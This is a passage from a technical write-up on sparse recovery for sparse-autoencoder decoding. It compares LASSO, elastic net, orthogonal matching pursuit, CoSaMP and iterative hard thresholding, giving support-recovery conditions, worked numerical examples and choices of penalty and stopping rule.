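Later work relaxed the condition on the dictionary. Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, required only δ_2k < √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and *A Note on Guaranteed Sparse Recovery via ℓ1-Minimization* reports improvements to about 0.45 and, for some k, 0.47. *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals* (2013) gives 1/3 as the sharp limit for conditions on δ_k alone. The running example has δ₂ = 0.4 and δ₃ = 0.57, so it fails all of these conditions. The LASSO can still find its atoms when t is small, because the conditions are meant to guarantee recovery for every possible support, and the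 example requires recovery for only one.

A researcher can estimate ‖e‖₂ more easily than ‖Dᵀe‖∞, but a bound based on length alone must hold for the worst direction of e. In the earlier example, 60 nearly perpendicular features of strength a are active in 2,304 dimensions, and the residual error has length 3.9a and a random direction. The bound for exactly sparse codes is 8.82 × 3.9a, or about 34a. The LASSO bound, with λ at twice the spurious correlation and κ at its maximum of 1, is about 17a. The code has length √60 · a, or about 7.7a, so a decoder that returned zero would have a smaller error than either bound guarantees.

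Candes and colleagues argued that no method could do fundamentally better against an arbitrary error. Even a decoder that knew S in advance and used least squares would have a coefficient error of about ‖e‖₂ if e lay in the span of the true atoms. If e has a random direction, however, only a fraction k/d of its energy falls in that span, and this ideal decoder's error is about 0.6a. The bounds show how the error scales but give little indication of its size on a typical activation.

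### Conditions for selecting the right atoms

None of these bounds excludes false atoms, such as feature 3 in the code (0.89, 0.39, 0.03). *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* does limit how many atoms the LASSO selects, to

64 φ_max k / φ²,

where φ_max is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD and φ² is the smallest restricted eigenvalue over supports of size k. But φ_max is at least m/d, which is 7.1 for 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, and φ² is at most 1. For k = 60 the limit is therefore at least 27,000 atoms, more than the dictionary contains.

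Exact selection requires a different argument, which starts from a test for LASSO solutions. A code ẑ with fitted residual r minimises the objective exactly when

dⱼ·r = λ sign(ẑⱼ) for every selected atom, and |dⱼ·r| ≤ λ for every other atom.

If an unselected atom had a correlation with the residual above λ, adding a little of it would reduce the reconstruction term by more than it increased the penalty. The primal-dual witness argument consists of building a candidate code on the true support and checking whether any atom outside the support has a correlation above λ. The code is the "primal" part, and the correlations divided by λ are the "dual" part, which certifies that the code solves the LASSO.

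1. Solve the LASSO using only the atoms in S. If the strengths keep their true signs, listed in a vector s of +1s and −1s, the solution is ẑ_S = z_S + D_S†e − λ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s.
2. Compute its residual, r = (I − P_S)e + λD_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s, where P_S again projects onto the span of the true atoms. The first part is the error that the true atoms cannot absorb. The second is the part of the true features that the penalty has left unexplained.
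3. Compute the correlation of r with each outside atom, dⱼ·(I − P_S)e + λ(D_S†dⱼ)·s. If its absolute value is at most λ for every j outside S, the candidate solves the full problem.

The second term in step 3 is at most λθ(S), because θ(S) is the largest possible absolute sum of D_S†dⱼ. So the outside atoms stay out if

|dⱼ·(I − P_S)e| < λ(1 − θ(S)) for every j outside S.

The strict inequality also guarantees that the LASSO solution is unique. If the coefficients must be nonnegative, only atoms with positive correlations can enter the solution, so there is no need to check the lower bound.

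*Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006) states an exact version. If the atoms in S are linearly independent, some LASSO solution has the correct signs if and only if the strengths in step 1 keep their signs and the correlations in step 3 are at most λ in magnitude. Wainwright credits earlier variants to Fuchs, Tropp, and Zhao and Yu, among others.

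Step 1 also sets a minimum strength for true features. A feature is safe if

|zᵢ| > |(D_S†e)ᵢ| + λ‖(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹‖∞,

where the last norm is the largest absolute row sum. This norm is 1 for perpendicular atoms and grows when active atoms resemble one another. For each active atom, add up its absolute cosines with the other active atoms, and let α be the largest of these sums. If α < 1, the norm is at most 1/(1 − α), so at α = 0.5 a feature may need up to twice the strength to survive the penalty.

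There is some evidence that this kind of overlap also affects language models themselves. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated concept directions from activations and computed a version of α divided by the number of directions. Higher values predicted which combinations of concepts a model would handle incorrectly in toy programming tasks, multi-step questions and multilingual factual recall.

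Together, the conditions leave a window for λ. It has to be large enough to exclude false atoms and small enough to keep the weakest true feature. In the running example, d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular to each other and to e, so step 1 gives strengths 1 − λ and 0.5 − λ, and feature 2 survives only if λ < 0.5. The residual is (λ, λ, t), whose correlation with d₃ is 0.8λ + 0.825t. Keeping this below λ requires

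t < 0.2425λ.

The largest error at which some λ still selects features 1 and 2 alone is therefore just over 0.12, about a quarter of the strength of the weaker true feature. With a larger error, d₃ enters before d₂ as λ falls.

### Accurate strengths with the wrong atoms

At t = 0.05, the window runs from λ = 0.21 to 0.5. The table compares a λ inside this window with λ = 0.1, before and after a least-squares refit on the selected atoms.

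| Decoder | Code | Coefficient error | Reconstruction error | Atoms selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | (0.89, 0.39, 0.03) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1, 2, 3 |
| λ = 0.4 | (0.60, 0.10, 0) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1, 2 |
| λ = 0.1, refitted | (0.98, 0.48, 0.06) | 0.07 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| λ = 0.4, refitted | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | 1, 2 |

Without refitting, the smaller penalty gives more accurate strengths and a better reconstruction, but only the larger one selects the right atoms. This tradeoff comes from shrinkage. For perpendicular atoms, the LASSO reduces every selected strength by λ, so raising λ to exclude a false atom also makes the true strengths less accurate.

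With refitting, the LASSO selects the atoms using a large λ, and least squares then estimates their strengths without a penalty. If the support is right, the remaining coefficient error is D_S†e. But refitting can't repair a wrong support. In the third row it doubles the false feature's strength from 0.03 to 0.06, and the reconstruction is perfect because three independent atoms can reproduce any vector in three dimensions.

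Another remedy is to decode with a small λ and then drop weak coefficients. If no coefficient is off by more than B, every coefficient above B in absolute value belongs to a true feature, and every true feature stronger than 2B exceeds that cutoff. At λ = 0.1, a cutoff of 0.12 would remove feature 3 and keep the other two. This method requires a small coefficient error but not θ(S) < 1. However, a usable B is hard to find. In this example, using the theoretical bound of 0.98 as the cutoff would remove every feature.

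The conflict is sharper for the constrained decoder. With ε = t, the exact length of the error, it selects d₃ for every t > 0. If the code uses only atoms 1 and 2, only the true code meets the constraint. Adding a little of d₃ shortens the residual, so the other two coefficients can shrink by more than d₃ adds to the absolute sum. The decoder excludes d₃ only if ε is at least 5.9 times the length of the error. The theorem of Candes and colleagues still applies to problems like this when the dictionary meets its conditions, because it bounds the distance between the decoded and true codes without guaranteeing the correct support.

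### False selections from shrinkage

The residual in step 2 would contain part of the true features even if e were zero. For nearly perpendicular atoms, that part has length about λ√k, so it grows with the number of active features. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, call it shrinkage noise, because an inactive atom can correlate with it by chance. The LASSO path is the sequence of solutions as λ falls from a high value towards zero.

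One simulation used 1,000 random atoms in 1,010 dimensions, with 200 atoms active at equal strengths well above the noise. Since there were more dimensions than atoms, ordinary least squares could rank the atoms, and the 200 with the largest estimates were almost certain to be the active ones. But when the LASSO had found half the active atoms, more than 8% of its selections were false, and when it had found all of them, 19% were. Over 100 repetitions, the LASSO had found on average only 16% of the active atoms when it made its first false selection.

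Stronger features do not solve the problem. Finding them at a given point on the path requires a proportionally larger λ, which creates proportionally more shrinkage noise. Su and colleagues proved that, for random Gaussian dictionaries with a fixed share of atoms active, there is a trade-off between finding true features and avoiding false ones that holds at any strength, with or without noise. When the LASSO finds every true feature, the smallest achievable share of false selections is

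q = 2(1 − p)Φ(−c) / [2(1 − p)Φ(−c) + p],

where p = k/m and c is the largest solution of

2(1 − p)[(1 + c²)Φ(−c) − cφ(c)] + p(1 + c²) = d/m.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. The LASSO behaves roughly like a procedure that adds Gaussian noise to each coefficient and keeps those that are then more than c standard deviations from zero. The share of all atoms that are inactive but exceed the cutoff is therefore 2(1 − p)Φ(−c). For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the formula gives the following.

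| Active features k | Smallest share of false selections when all true features are found |
|---|---|
| 60 | practically 0 |
| 120 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 9% |
| 300 | 36% |

The change comes near k = d/(2 ln m), which is about 119 here. Wainwright's theorem gives almost the same limit for exact recovery with random atoms. Success requires d > 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1, which here means k below about 113, as well as a suitable λ and strong enough features.

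These are limits for very large problems. Su and colleagues also tested a smaller one, with 18 active features out of 1,000 in 250 dimensions. Without noise, the formula closely matched the simulations, and an average of 1.7% of selections were false once the LASSO had found every true feature. With noise, the average was 13.4%. If the atoms had unit length, the noise made up only about 14% of the activation's energy, less than many SAEs leave unexplained.

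One can include a residual error in the estimate by adding its energy to the shrinkage noise. For the 60 features of strength a, the step 2 residual has squared length of about 60λ² + 15a². Its largest correlation with a random outside atom is about √(2 ln m / d) times its length. Keeping that below λ requires

60λ² + 15a² ≤ λ²d/(2 ln m) ≈ 119λ²,

so λ has to be at least 0.5a. At the other end, chance overlaps among the true atoms and with e start to eliminate a true feature at about 0.65a. The LASSO can therefore select all 60 features correctly, but only within a narrow range of λ.

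The general condition θ(S) < 1 would not have shown this, because θ(S) is about 1.4 for random atoms at these sizes. This value takes the worst possible sign for each of the 60 contributions to an outside atom's correlation. For any one sign pattern, most of the contributions cancel, and the largest value of |(D_S†dⱼ)·s| is about 0.7. Trained atoms are more alike than random ones, so this calculation is a best case, and a real dictionary may not come close to it.

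Su and colleagues also showed that the trade-off comes from the absolute-value penalty. If the true features are all equally strong, that strength is large enough, and k < d, a decoder that penalises the number of atoms it uses can find nearly all the true features with almost no false ones, because it does not shrink their strengths. Running this decoder may take exponential time.

### Choosing λ when the error is unknown

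The condition λ ≥ 2‖Dᵀe‖∞ depends on an error that nobody observes. As *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* notes, one usually cannot compute the right-hand side, so statisticians bound it using assumptions about the noise. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension, *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* calls for λ just above

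2σ√(2 ln m),

twice the typical size of the largest correlation. In the 60-feature example, σ = 0.08a and the rule gives λ = 0.71a. That is slightly above the range that selects every feature, so it might lose one of them.

Residual errors in language models are not independent noise, so this formula is at best a starting point. The LASSO residual can't show whether λ was high enough, because the optimality conditions force ‖Dᵀr‖∞ to equal λ whenever the code is nonzero. Refitting the selected coefficients by least squares removes the shrinkage if the support is correct, and the new residual's correlations with the unselected atoms then give a more useful estimate.

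A more direct method is to calibrate λ on activations with known codes. One can take sparse codes from a decoder, multiply them by D, add fitted residuals from other tokens, and see which λ recovers the codes' supports. These residuals have realistic directions, but taking them from other tokens breaks any link between the error and the active features. They also lack the part of the original error that the decoder fitted with features, which is often the most harmful part, so the calibrated λ may be too low.

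The penalty λ should also scale with the length of the activation. Doubling x and λ together doubles the code and leaves the support unchanged, so a fixed λ removes more features from short activations than from long ones. Scaling every activation to length 1 before decoding avoids this. A dense component is harder to allow for, because it can raise the spurious correlation on almost every token.

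Tuning λ for reconstruction gives values that are too low for selection, because the reconstruction error never increases as λ falls. Many researchers instead adjust λ until the average number of active atoms reaches a target. This makes the codes comparable with those of a TopK encoder, but it doesn't show whether the right atoms were selected.

### Near-duplicate atoms and the ridge term

If two atoms are nearly identical, a small change in the activation can make the LASSO switch from one to the other. For example, if two atoms have inner product 0.98, so that they are 0.2 apart, and λ = 0.1, then an activation equal to the first atom has the code (0.9, 0), and one equal to the second has the code (0, 0.9). Moving the activation by 0.2 therefore moves the code by 1.27. If the atoms are identical, the LASSO has no unique solution, because any split of the strength between them gives the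 same objective value.

The standard remedy, the elastic net, adds a ridge term λ₂‖z‖₂² to the objective. Splitting a strength between two atoms lowers the sum of squares, so the solution becomes unique and changes gradually. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved two facts about it. On any set of active atoms, the curvature of the objective is at least 2λ₂ in every direction, even if the atoms are identical. And for any two activations,

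‖ẑ(x₁) − ẑ(x₂)‖₂ ≤ ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂ / (2√(2λ₂)).

At λ₂ = 0.125, any change in the activation changes the code by at most the same distance. The code for the first of the two similar atoms becomes (0.44, 0.36), and changing the activation to the second atom moves the code by only 0.1. The ridge term makes the strengths stable, but the support now contains both atoms for one feature, so the code no longer selects between them.

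The ridge term also shrinks an isolated feature's strength from z − λ to (z − λ)/(1 + 2λ₂), a further loss of 20% at λ₂ = 0.125. The lost strength stays in the residual, where it can correlate with absent atoms. In the running example, this lowers the largest tolerable error from 0.12 to 0.07. A ridge term can therefore reduce switching between similar atoms while making false selections more likely. If λ₂ is too large relative to λ, the codes become dense.

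A very small λ₂ has negligible drawbacks but also negligible benefits. Chaudhry and colleagues used λ₂ = 10⁻⁴ for Llama 3.1 8B. At that value, the theorem allows the code to move about 35 times as far as the activation, and the codes for the pair with inner product 0.98 are almost identical to the LASSO's.

The method also gives each atom its own penalty, λwᵢ, to reduce shrinkage. The weight wᵢ falls as the atom's average activation over recent training data rises. This reduces shrinkage for common features, but a rare feature can have a low average, and so a high penalty, even if it is strong when present. The weights range from 0.01 to 10, so a rare feature may need up to a thousand times the strength of a common one to overcome its penalty.

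Chaudhry and colleagues also prove that their method finds the correct support without the condition θ(S) < 1, but this is a "global support", the set of features active anywhere in the dataset. In the theorem's limit, the absolute-value penalty disappears for all of those features, leaving only the ridge term. The theorem therefore does not show that a single token's code is sparse or contains the right features.

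Their experiments compared new SAEs trained with this objective to TopK SAEs. On Pythia 70M, a small language model, with about 32 active atoms, the new method reduced the share of atoms that were never active from 13.9% to 1.3%, but it also reduced explained variance from 0.76 to 0.72. With about 16 active atoms, it did worse on both measures. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary of 131,072 atoms and about 32 active, it reduced the share of inactive atoms from 88% to 55%, but explained variance dropped from 0.51 to 0.20.

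The TopK SAEs were at a disadvantage because they were trained without the auxiliary loss that normally revives inactive atoms. The ridge term was not enough by itself. On Pythia, an elastic net without the adaptive weights produced dense codes, and the matrix of inner products between active atoms was nearly singular, with a median condition number above 10¹³.

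## Decoding with greedy pursuit and choosing when to stop

The LASSO selects false atoms partly because its penalty leaves part of every active feature in the residual, and absent atoms can match that part. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) refits the selected atoms without a penalty after each choice, so it does not leave this part behind. But OMP never reverses a choice, and it needs a stopping rule.

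### What one correct step requires

OMP starts with no atoms selected and a residual r equal to the activation x. It then repeats three operations:

1. Compute the correlation dⱼ·r for every atom and select the atom with the largest absolute value.
2. Refit the strengths of all selected atoms to x by least squares.
3. Subtract the fit from x to get the new residual, and check the stopping rule.

After each refit, the residual r is perpendicular to every selected atom, so OMP never selects an atom twice. If strengths must be nonnegative, we select the atom with the largest positive correlation and keep the strengths nonnegative in the refit. Computing all the correlations takes about as much work as one pass through an SAE's encoder, so selecting 60 atoms takes about as much work as 60 passes, or less if we precompute the inner products between atoms.

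Suppose that OMP has selected only true atoms so far, and call this set T. With P_T as the projection onto their span, the residual is

r = (I − P_T)Dz + (I − P_T)e,

the remaining signal plus the remaining error. Let M be the largest correlation between the remaining signal and any true atom, and N the largest correlation between the remaining error and any atom at all. The remaining signal is a combination of atoms in S, so no outside atom correlates with it by more than θ(S)M. The error can lower the best true atom's score by at most N and raise an outside atom's score by at most N. The next choice is therefore correct if M − N > θ(S)M + N, or

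(1 − θ(S))M > 2N.

### From one step to the whole support

A guarantee for all k steps requires a lower bound on M and an upper bound on N. If ‖e‖₂ ≤ b, then N ≤ b, because atoms have length 1 and a projection cannot lengthen e. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of D_SᵀD_S, which is 1 when the active atoms are perpendicular and smaller when they overlap. M is at least λ_min times the root-mean-square strength of the true features still to be found, and so at least λ_min times the weakest strength. Every choice is correct if all true strengths are at least 2b / [(1 − θ(S))λ_min].

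When μ < 1/(2k − 1), coherence limits both unknown quantities: θ(S) is at most kμ/(1 − (k − 1)μ), and λ_min is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. Substituting these values gives the standard theorem. OMP recovers exactly the support S if it stops once ‖r‖₂ ≤ b and

|zᵢ| ≥ 2b / (1 − (2k − 1)μ) for every i in S.

The stopping rule works because the residual after k correct steps is (I − P_S)e, whose length is at most b. Before then, the missing features contribute a length of more than 2b, and the error can cancel at most b of it, so the residual is still longer than b. With the correct support, the error in the refitted strengths has length at most b/√(1 − (k − 1)μ).

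Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov proved this result in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (2006). In *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Signal Recovery With Noise* (2011), Cai and Wang extended it to codes with weak features and to random noise. The two papers' conditions are equivalent, since rearranging either inequality gives the other, although Cai and Wang describe theirs as less demanding.

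*A Sharp Condition for Exact Support Recovery of Sparse Signals* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gives a version based on restricted isometry. It requires δ_(k+1) < 1/√(k + 1) and strengths above 2b/(1 − √(k + 1)·δ_(k+1)). The limit on δ_(k+1) is sharp, because for any k ≥ 2 and any value from the limit up to 1, OMP can fail to recover a k-sparse code for some dictionary with that value.

With 60 active features, the coherence theorem requires μ < 0.0084. Among 16,384 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the largest inner product is about 0.13, so the theorem covers at most four active features. Donoho and colleagues called their conditions "unduly restrictive" because they have to hold for every dictionary, code and error.

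### Why OMP beats the LASSO in the running example

In the running example, x = (1, 0.5, t), and the true atoms are d₁ and d₂. At the first step, the correlations with d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 1, 0.5 and 0.6 + 0.825t, so OMP correctly selects d₁ if t < 0.485. The refit then removes feature 1 and leaves the residual r = (0, 0.5, t). Now d₂ has correlation 0.5 and d₃ has 0.2 + 0.825t, so OMP selects d₂ if t < 0.364. The table compares this limit with the limits for other decoders and those guaranteed by the theorems.

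| Guarantee or decoder | Largest t |
|---|---|
| Theorem of Wen and colleagues for OMP | 0.005 |
| OMP condition using θ(S) and the length of e | 0.05 |
| OMP condition using θ(S) and the actual correlations of e | 0.12 |
| LASSO with the best λ | 0.12 |
| Exact search for the best pair of atoms | 0.31 |
| OMP, stopped after two steps | 0.36 |

OMP tolerates three times as large an error as the LASSO because its residual contains only feature 2, while the LASSO's contains an equal mixture of features 1 and 2. The LASSO always leaves this mixture because it shrinks both features by λ. An equal mixture is the worst case, and it gives θ(S) = 0.8. With only feature 2 left, d₃ correlates with the residual just 0.4 times as strongly as d₂ does. If both features had strength 1, OMP's first step would also act on an equal mixture, and both decoders would tolerate errors up to 0.24.

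OMP still selects the true atom at t = 0.33, where an exact search selects atoms 1 and 3 because they fit x more closely. OMP compares the atoms' correlations (0.5 against 0.47) rather than how well x would be fitted after adding each one, and here that happens to favour the true atom.

As t grows past 0.364, OMP misses the weaker feature, feature 2, but still finds feature 1, because both must score higher than the same error. Cai and Wang proved more generally that, with the same limit on coherence, OMP makes only correct choices until it has found every feature stronger than 2√k·b / (1 − (2k − 1)μ). After that, it may select weaker features, false ones, or both.

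### Random errors

A guarantee that covers every error of a given length can't be much better than the ones above. Wang (2015) proved in *Support Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit in the Presence of Noise* that OMP can recover every k-sparse code only if the sparse part of the activation has more than k times the energy of the error. This is because k perpendicular features of strength a have total energy ka², and an error of energy a² that lies along an absent atom looks exactly like one more feature. In the earlier example with 60 features of strength a and an error of length 3.9a, the ratio is only about 4, and it would have to exceed 60.

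Errors in random directions are much less harmful. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension, Cai and Wang replace the length of the error with its typical largest correlation. OMP stops when no atom's correlation with r exceeds

σ√(2(1 + η) ln m),

and each true strength has to be at least twice this cutoff, divided by 1 − (2k − 1)μ. The probability of failure is at most k/(m^η √(2 ln m)), so a larger η buys more certainty at the cost of the weakest features. In the 60-feature example, σ is 0.08a. With η = 0.5 and the coherence term left out, the required strength is 0.87a and the failure probability is at most 11%. The theorem based on length would require a strength of at least 7.7a.

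Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*, compared OMP with an ideal decoder that knows the support in advance. They showed that, for sufficiently sparse codes, OMP's error is at most a constant times ln m times the ideal decoder's error. The ln m factor arises because OMP has to find the support. It disappears if all features are strong enough for OMP to find them, because the final refit is then the same calculation as the ideal decoder's.

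The coherence term is still an obstacle because the most similar pair of atoms alone determines it. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Chi and Calderbank, 2012) therefore adds a condition on average coherence, which describes how atoms overlap overall. Under the paper's conditions, OMP recovers the support with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k ln m. Here k ln m is about 580, a quarter of the 2,304 dimensions.

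A direct estimate for random atoms also suggests that OMP works well at these sizes. At the first step, the highest score among the 16,324 inactive atoms is about 0.8a, due to chance overlaps, while the highest among the 60 active atoms is about 1.4a. By the last step, the inactive atoms reach only 0.37a, while even a true feature whose score is lowered by chance reaches nearly 0.8a. OMP should therefore find all 60 features, and by a wider margin than the LASSO, which needed λ between 0.5a and 0.65a.

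### When the LASSO does better

OMP's advantage can reverse when several strong features together resemble an absent atom. Take three perpendicular true atoms with strengths 1, 1 and 0.1, no residual error, and a fourth atom that should stay inactive:

d₄ = (0.6, 0.6, −0.5, 0.17).

The activation is (1, 1, 0.1, 0). Its correlation with d₄ is 1.15, higher than with any true atom, so OMP selects d₄ first and cannot find all three true atoms within three steps. The LASSO also selects d₄ first when λ is high, but drops it when λ falls to 0.25. Below 0.1, it selects exactly the three true atoms.

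The results differ because, for small enough λ, the LASSO's success depends only on the signs of the true features, whereas OMP's depends on their strengths. The negative overlap of d₄ with feature 3 therefore counts in full for the LASSO, however weak that feature is, but in OMP the two strong features outweigh the weak one. If the strengths were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, d₄ would score only 0.85 at the first step, and OMP would find the right atoms.

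This fits Zhang's (2010) observation, in *Sparse Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit under RIP*, that the LASSO often does better when feature strengths are similar and OMP when they fall off rapidly. *Perturbation Analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Ding, Chen and Gu, 2013) quantifies the benefit of decay. If each feature is at least α times as strong as the next, the k in the paper's restricted isometry condition can be replaced by a smaller number that is always below (α + 1)/(α − 1). For α = 2 that bound is 3, however many features are active. With 60 active features, α = 1.1 only lowers the number to about 21, even though the strongest feature is then nearly 300 times as strong as the weakest.

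Experiments by Donoho and colleagues seem to favour the absolute-sum approach more broadly, but they are weak evidence about which decoder selects fewer false atoms. The 30,000 trials used a dictionary combining two perpendicular bases, with one to three active atoms, normally distributed strengths and ten levels of noise. Minimising the absolute sum found the support almost perfectly, whereas OMP did worse and eventually failed as the noise increased. However, Donoho and colleagues scored the absolute-sum method by the share of the code's energy on true atoms. This measure hardly penalises the many small false coefficients that the method typically produces.

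### Choosing when to stop

OMP commonly stops in one of three cases: after a fixed number of steps k, when the residual is short enough, or when no atom correlates strongly with the residual. Comparisons with a TopK encoder usually fix k. If k equals the true number of active features, we don't need to know the size of the error. But the true number varies from token to token. If k = 60 suits the average token, OMP has to take 20 extra steps on a token with 40 active features, and those steps fit the residual error.

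How much can a spare slot explain? If the error is spread evenly over all directions, its largest squared cosine with any of m atoms is about

2 ln m / d = 2 × 9.7 / 2304 ≈ 0.8%.

The best spare slot therefore removes about 0.8% of the error's energy. In the 60-feature example, the false atom gets a strength of about 0.36a, which is large enough to be mistaken for a moderately weak feature. Each further slot removes slightly less, but 60 spare slots together would remove about a quarter of the error's energy and lower the unexplained share of the activation from 20% to about 15%, even though all 60 atoms are false. Better reconstruction at a higher k is therefore not evidence that the extra atoms are real, unless each explains clearly more than a false atom would.

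The other two rules adapt to the token but differ in how precisely they must be set. The table shows what happens in the 60-feature example if the setting is off by 10%, assuming nearly perpendicular atoms and an evenly spread error.

| OMP stops | Good setting | Setting 10% too low | Setting 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed number of steps | 60 | Misses 6 true features | Adds 6 false atoms |
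| When the residual is short enough | 3.9a | Adds about 30 false atoms | Misses 3 true features |
| When the largest correlation is low enough | 0.5a | No change | No change |

The residual's length is a poor stopping signal because one missing feature barely changes it. Finding the last of the 60 features reduces the length only from about 3.95a to 3.8a, but it reduces the largest correlation from around a to 0.36a. Even under ideal Gaussian noise, the length threshold that Cai and Wang recommend is about 6% above the error's typical length, which is enough here to stop OMP two features early.

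A limit on the residual's length works better in OMP than in the constrained form of the LASSO. In the running example, the constrained LASSO always selects d₃ when the limit is exactly t. With the same limit, OMP stops after two steps with the right atoms, as long as t < 0.364.

The guarantee for the correlation rule is weaker when the errors are not random. If we know only that ‖Dᵀe‖∞ ≤ b_∞, the required strength grows by a factor of 1 + √k/√(1 − (k − 1)μ), which is at least 8.7 at k = 60. The factor arises because the refits subtract the projection of e onto the selected atoms, and that projection can correlate strongly with another atom even though e itself does not. Shen and Li (2018), in *Sparse Signals Recovery from Noisy Measurements by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, derived a restricted isometry version of this guarantee, which also has a factor of about √k.

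Cai and Wang guarantee that OMP selects no false atoms, even when some true features are very weak, by making it stop much earlier, at a residual length of at least (1 + 2√k)b. At k = 60 that is 16.5b, or 64a. The activation has a length of only 8.7a, so OMP would stop before selecting anything.

In practice, the size of the error is unknown and varies between tokens. To avoid estimating it, one can set the cutoff on the ratio used earlier to test residuals, the largest correlation divided by the residual's length. This ratio is about 0.25 when one feature of strength a is still missing, compared with 0.09 for an evenly spread error, so a cutoff of around 0.15 would separate the two cases. Real errors are less evenly spread and may need a higher cutoff.

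None of these rules helps against an error that resembles a particular atom. If an inactive atom scores 0.7a because it resembles a missing feature, it would pass the correlation rule at any cutoff low enough to keep true features of similar strength.

### Decoders that revise earlier choices

In the example with d₄, OMP would have succeeded with one more step. After four steps it has selected all four atoms. The activation is an exact combination of the three true ones, so the refit gives d₄ a strength of zero. Selecting too many atoms and then discarding the weak ones can therefore correct an early mistake.

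Zhang's main theorem relies on selecting too many. If δ_31k ≤ 1/3, OMP run for 30k steps gives

‖ẑ − z‖₂ ≤ 8.5‖e‖₂.

For random dictionaries, this kind of condition requires a number of dimensions proportional to k ln m, while coherence conditions require a number proportional to k² ln m. However, at least 29 of every 30 atoms in the selected support are false. With 60 active features, the theorem requires 1,800 steps in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

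CoSaMP (compressive sampling matching pursuit), by Needell and Tropp, discards atoms as it goes. It keeps a code with k atoms and improves it in rounds:

1. Find the 2k atoms that correlate most with the residual and add them to the current k.
2. Refit all of these atoms, up to 3k in total, by least squares.
3. Keep the k largest strengths, set the others to zero and compute the new residual.

In the example with d₄, one round is enough. The refit covers all four atoms and gives d₄ zero strength, so the last operation removes it.

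As Zhang notes, the stability guarantee for CoSaMP assumes δ_4k ≤ 0.1. One can derive a bound by following a single round. Let h be the coefficient error at its start, and count any tail as part of e. The true features missing from the enlarged set have a combined strength of at most 0.22‖h‖₂ + 2.3‖e‖₂, because any atom left out scored no higher than those chosen instead. The refit multiplies this by at most 1.11 and adds at most 1.05‖e‖₂. Keeping only k atoms at most doubles the result, because the shortened code is at least as close to the refitted one as the true code is. Together,

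new error ≤ ½‖h‖₂ + 7.3‖e‖₂.

The initial error is halved in every round, and the coefficient error settles at no more than about 15‖e‖₂.

Iterative hard thresholding, which Blumensath and Davies analysed, avoids least squares altogether. It repeats

z_new = H_k(z_old + Dᵀ(x − Dz_old)),

where H_k keeps the k largest entries in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Starting from zero, the first iteration keeps the k largest entries of Dᵀx, just as a TopK encoder with weights Dᵀ would. Later iterations can replace those atoms.

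The argument for its stability is short. Before thresholding, the entries that matter differ from the true code by at most δ_3k‖h‖₂ + √(1 + δ_2k)·‖e‖₂, and thresholding at most doubles the difference. If δ_3k ≤ ¼, then

new error ≤ ½‖h‖₂ + 2.3‖e‖₂,

so the coefficient error settles at no more than about 4.6‖e‖₂. Without such a condition, convergence can be slow or fail. In the example with d₄, the method alternately adds and removes d₄ and needs about 160 iterations to reach the right code.

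Both bounds imply that the final code contains every feature stronger than the bound, though the code may also contain weaker false atoms. The bounds also assume much better dictionaries than are available. The 16,384 random atoms include a pair with an inner product of about 0.13, so δ_4k exceeds 0.1 even for k = 1. Revising choices may help in practice, especially when a dictionary contains atoms for combinations of features. But it doesn't solve the problem of spare slots, because both methods take k as an input and always fill all k slots when the error is spread over many atoms.

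### An imperfect dictionary

So far, the atoms have matched the true feature directions. Suppose instead that the true directions are the columns of a matrix D₀, and that the dictionary is D = D₀ + E. Then

x = D₀z + noise = Dz + (noise − Ez),

so the inaccuracy of the dictionary adds −Ez to the residual error. Unlike ordinary noise, this term grows in proportion to the features themselves. Doubling every strength doubles it too, so strong activations are no easier to decode than weak ones.

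Ding and colleagues combine this term with the tail and the noise into a single error. They prove that OMP finds the k strongest features in k steps if the weakest of them is more than three times as large as their limit on that error, and δ_(k+1) is small enough. If the dictionary is the only source of error and ε is its relative inaccuracy, measured on the worst set of k atoms, the limit is

1.23 · ε/(1 − ε) · ‖z‖₂.

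For 60 features of equal strength, ‖z‖₂ is 7.7 times the strength of each, so ε has to be below 3.4%. Ding and colleagues showed that the theorem is close to the best possible of its kind by building a counterexample with the same geometry as the running example, in which one outside atom has the same inner product with every true atom and the error lies along the remaining axis.

Again, the typical case is much milder than the worst. Suppose every atom has cosine 0.89 with the true direction and the deviations are unrelated to one another. Even with the right support, the code then leaves 1 − 0.89², or about 20%, of the activation's energy unexplained. This error is as large as the residual in the 60-feature example, and its spurious correlation is also only about 0.36a, so OMP can still find the right atoms. Slightly inaccurate atoms could thus account for a large residual without making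 the selection much worse.

An atom's deviation from its feature's true direction is harmful when it points towards another atom. If the true direction of feature 1 is 0.89d₁ + 0.45d₂, with d₁ and d₂ perpendicular, then every occurrence of feature 1 leaves 0.45 times its strength on d₂. At strength 5, d₂ has a score of about 2.2 after OMP has fitted d₁, so OMP will select d₂ before any genuine feature of strength 1. No stopping rule can exclude d₂ without also excluding the genuine feature. The false atom can be detected by comparing strengths across many tokens, because its strength stays close to half that of d₁.

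## Decoding with a one-pass encoder

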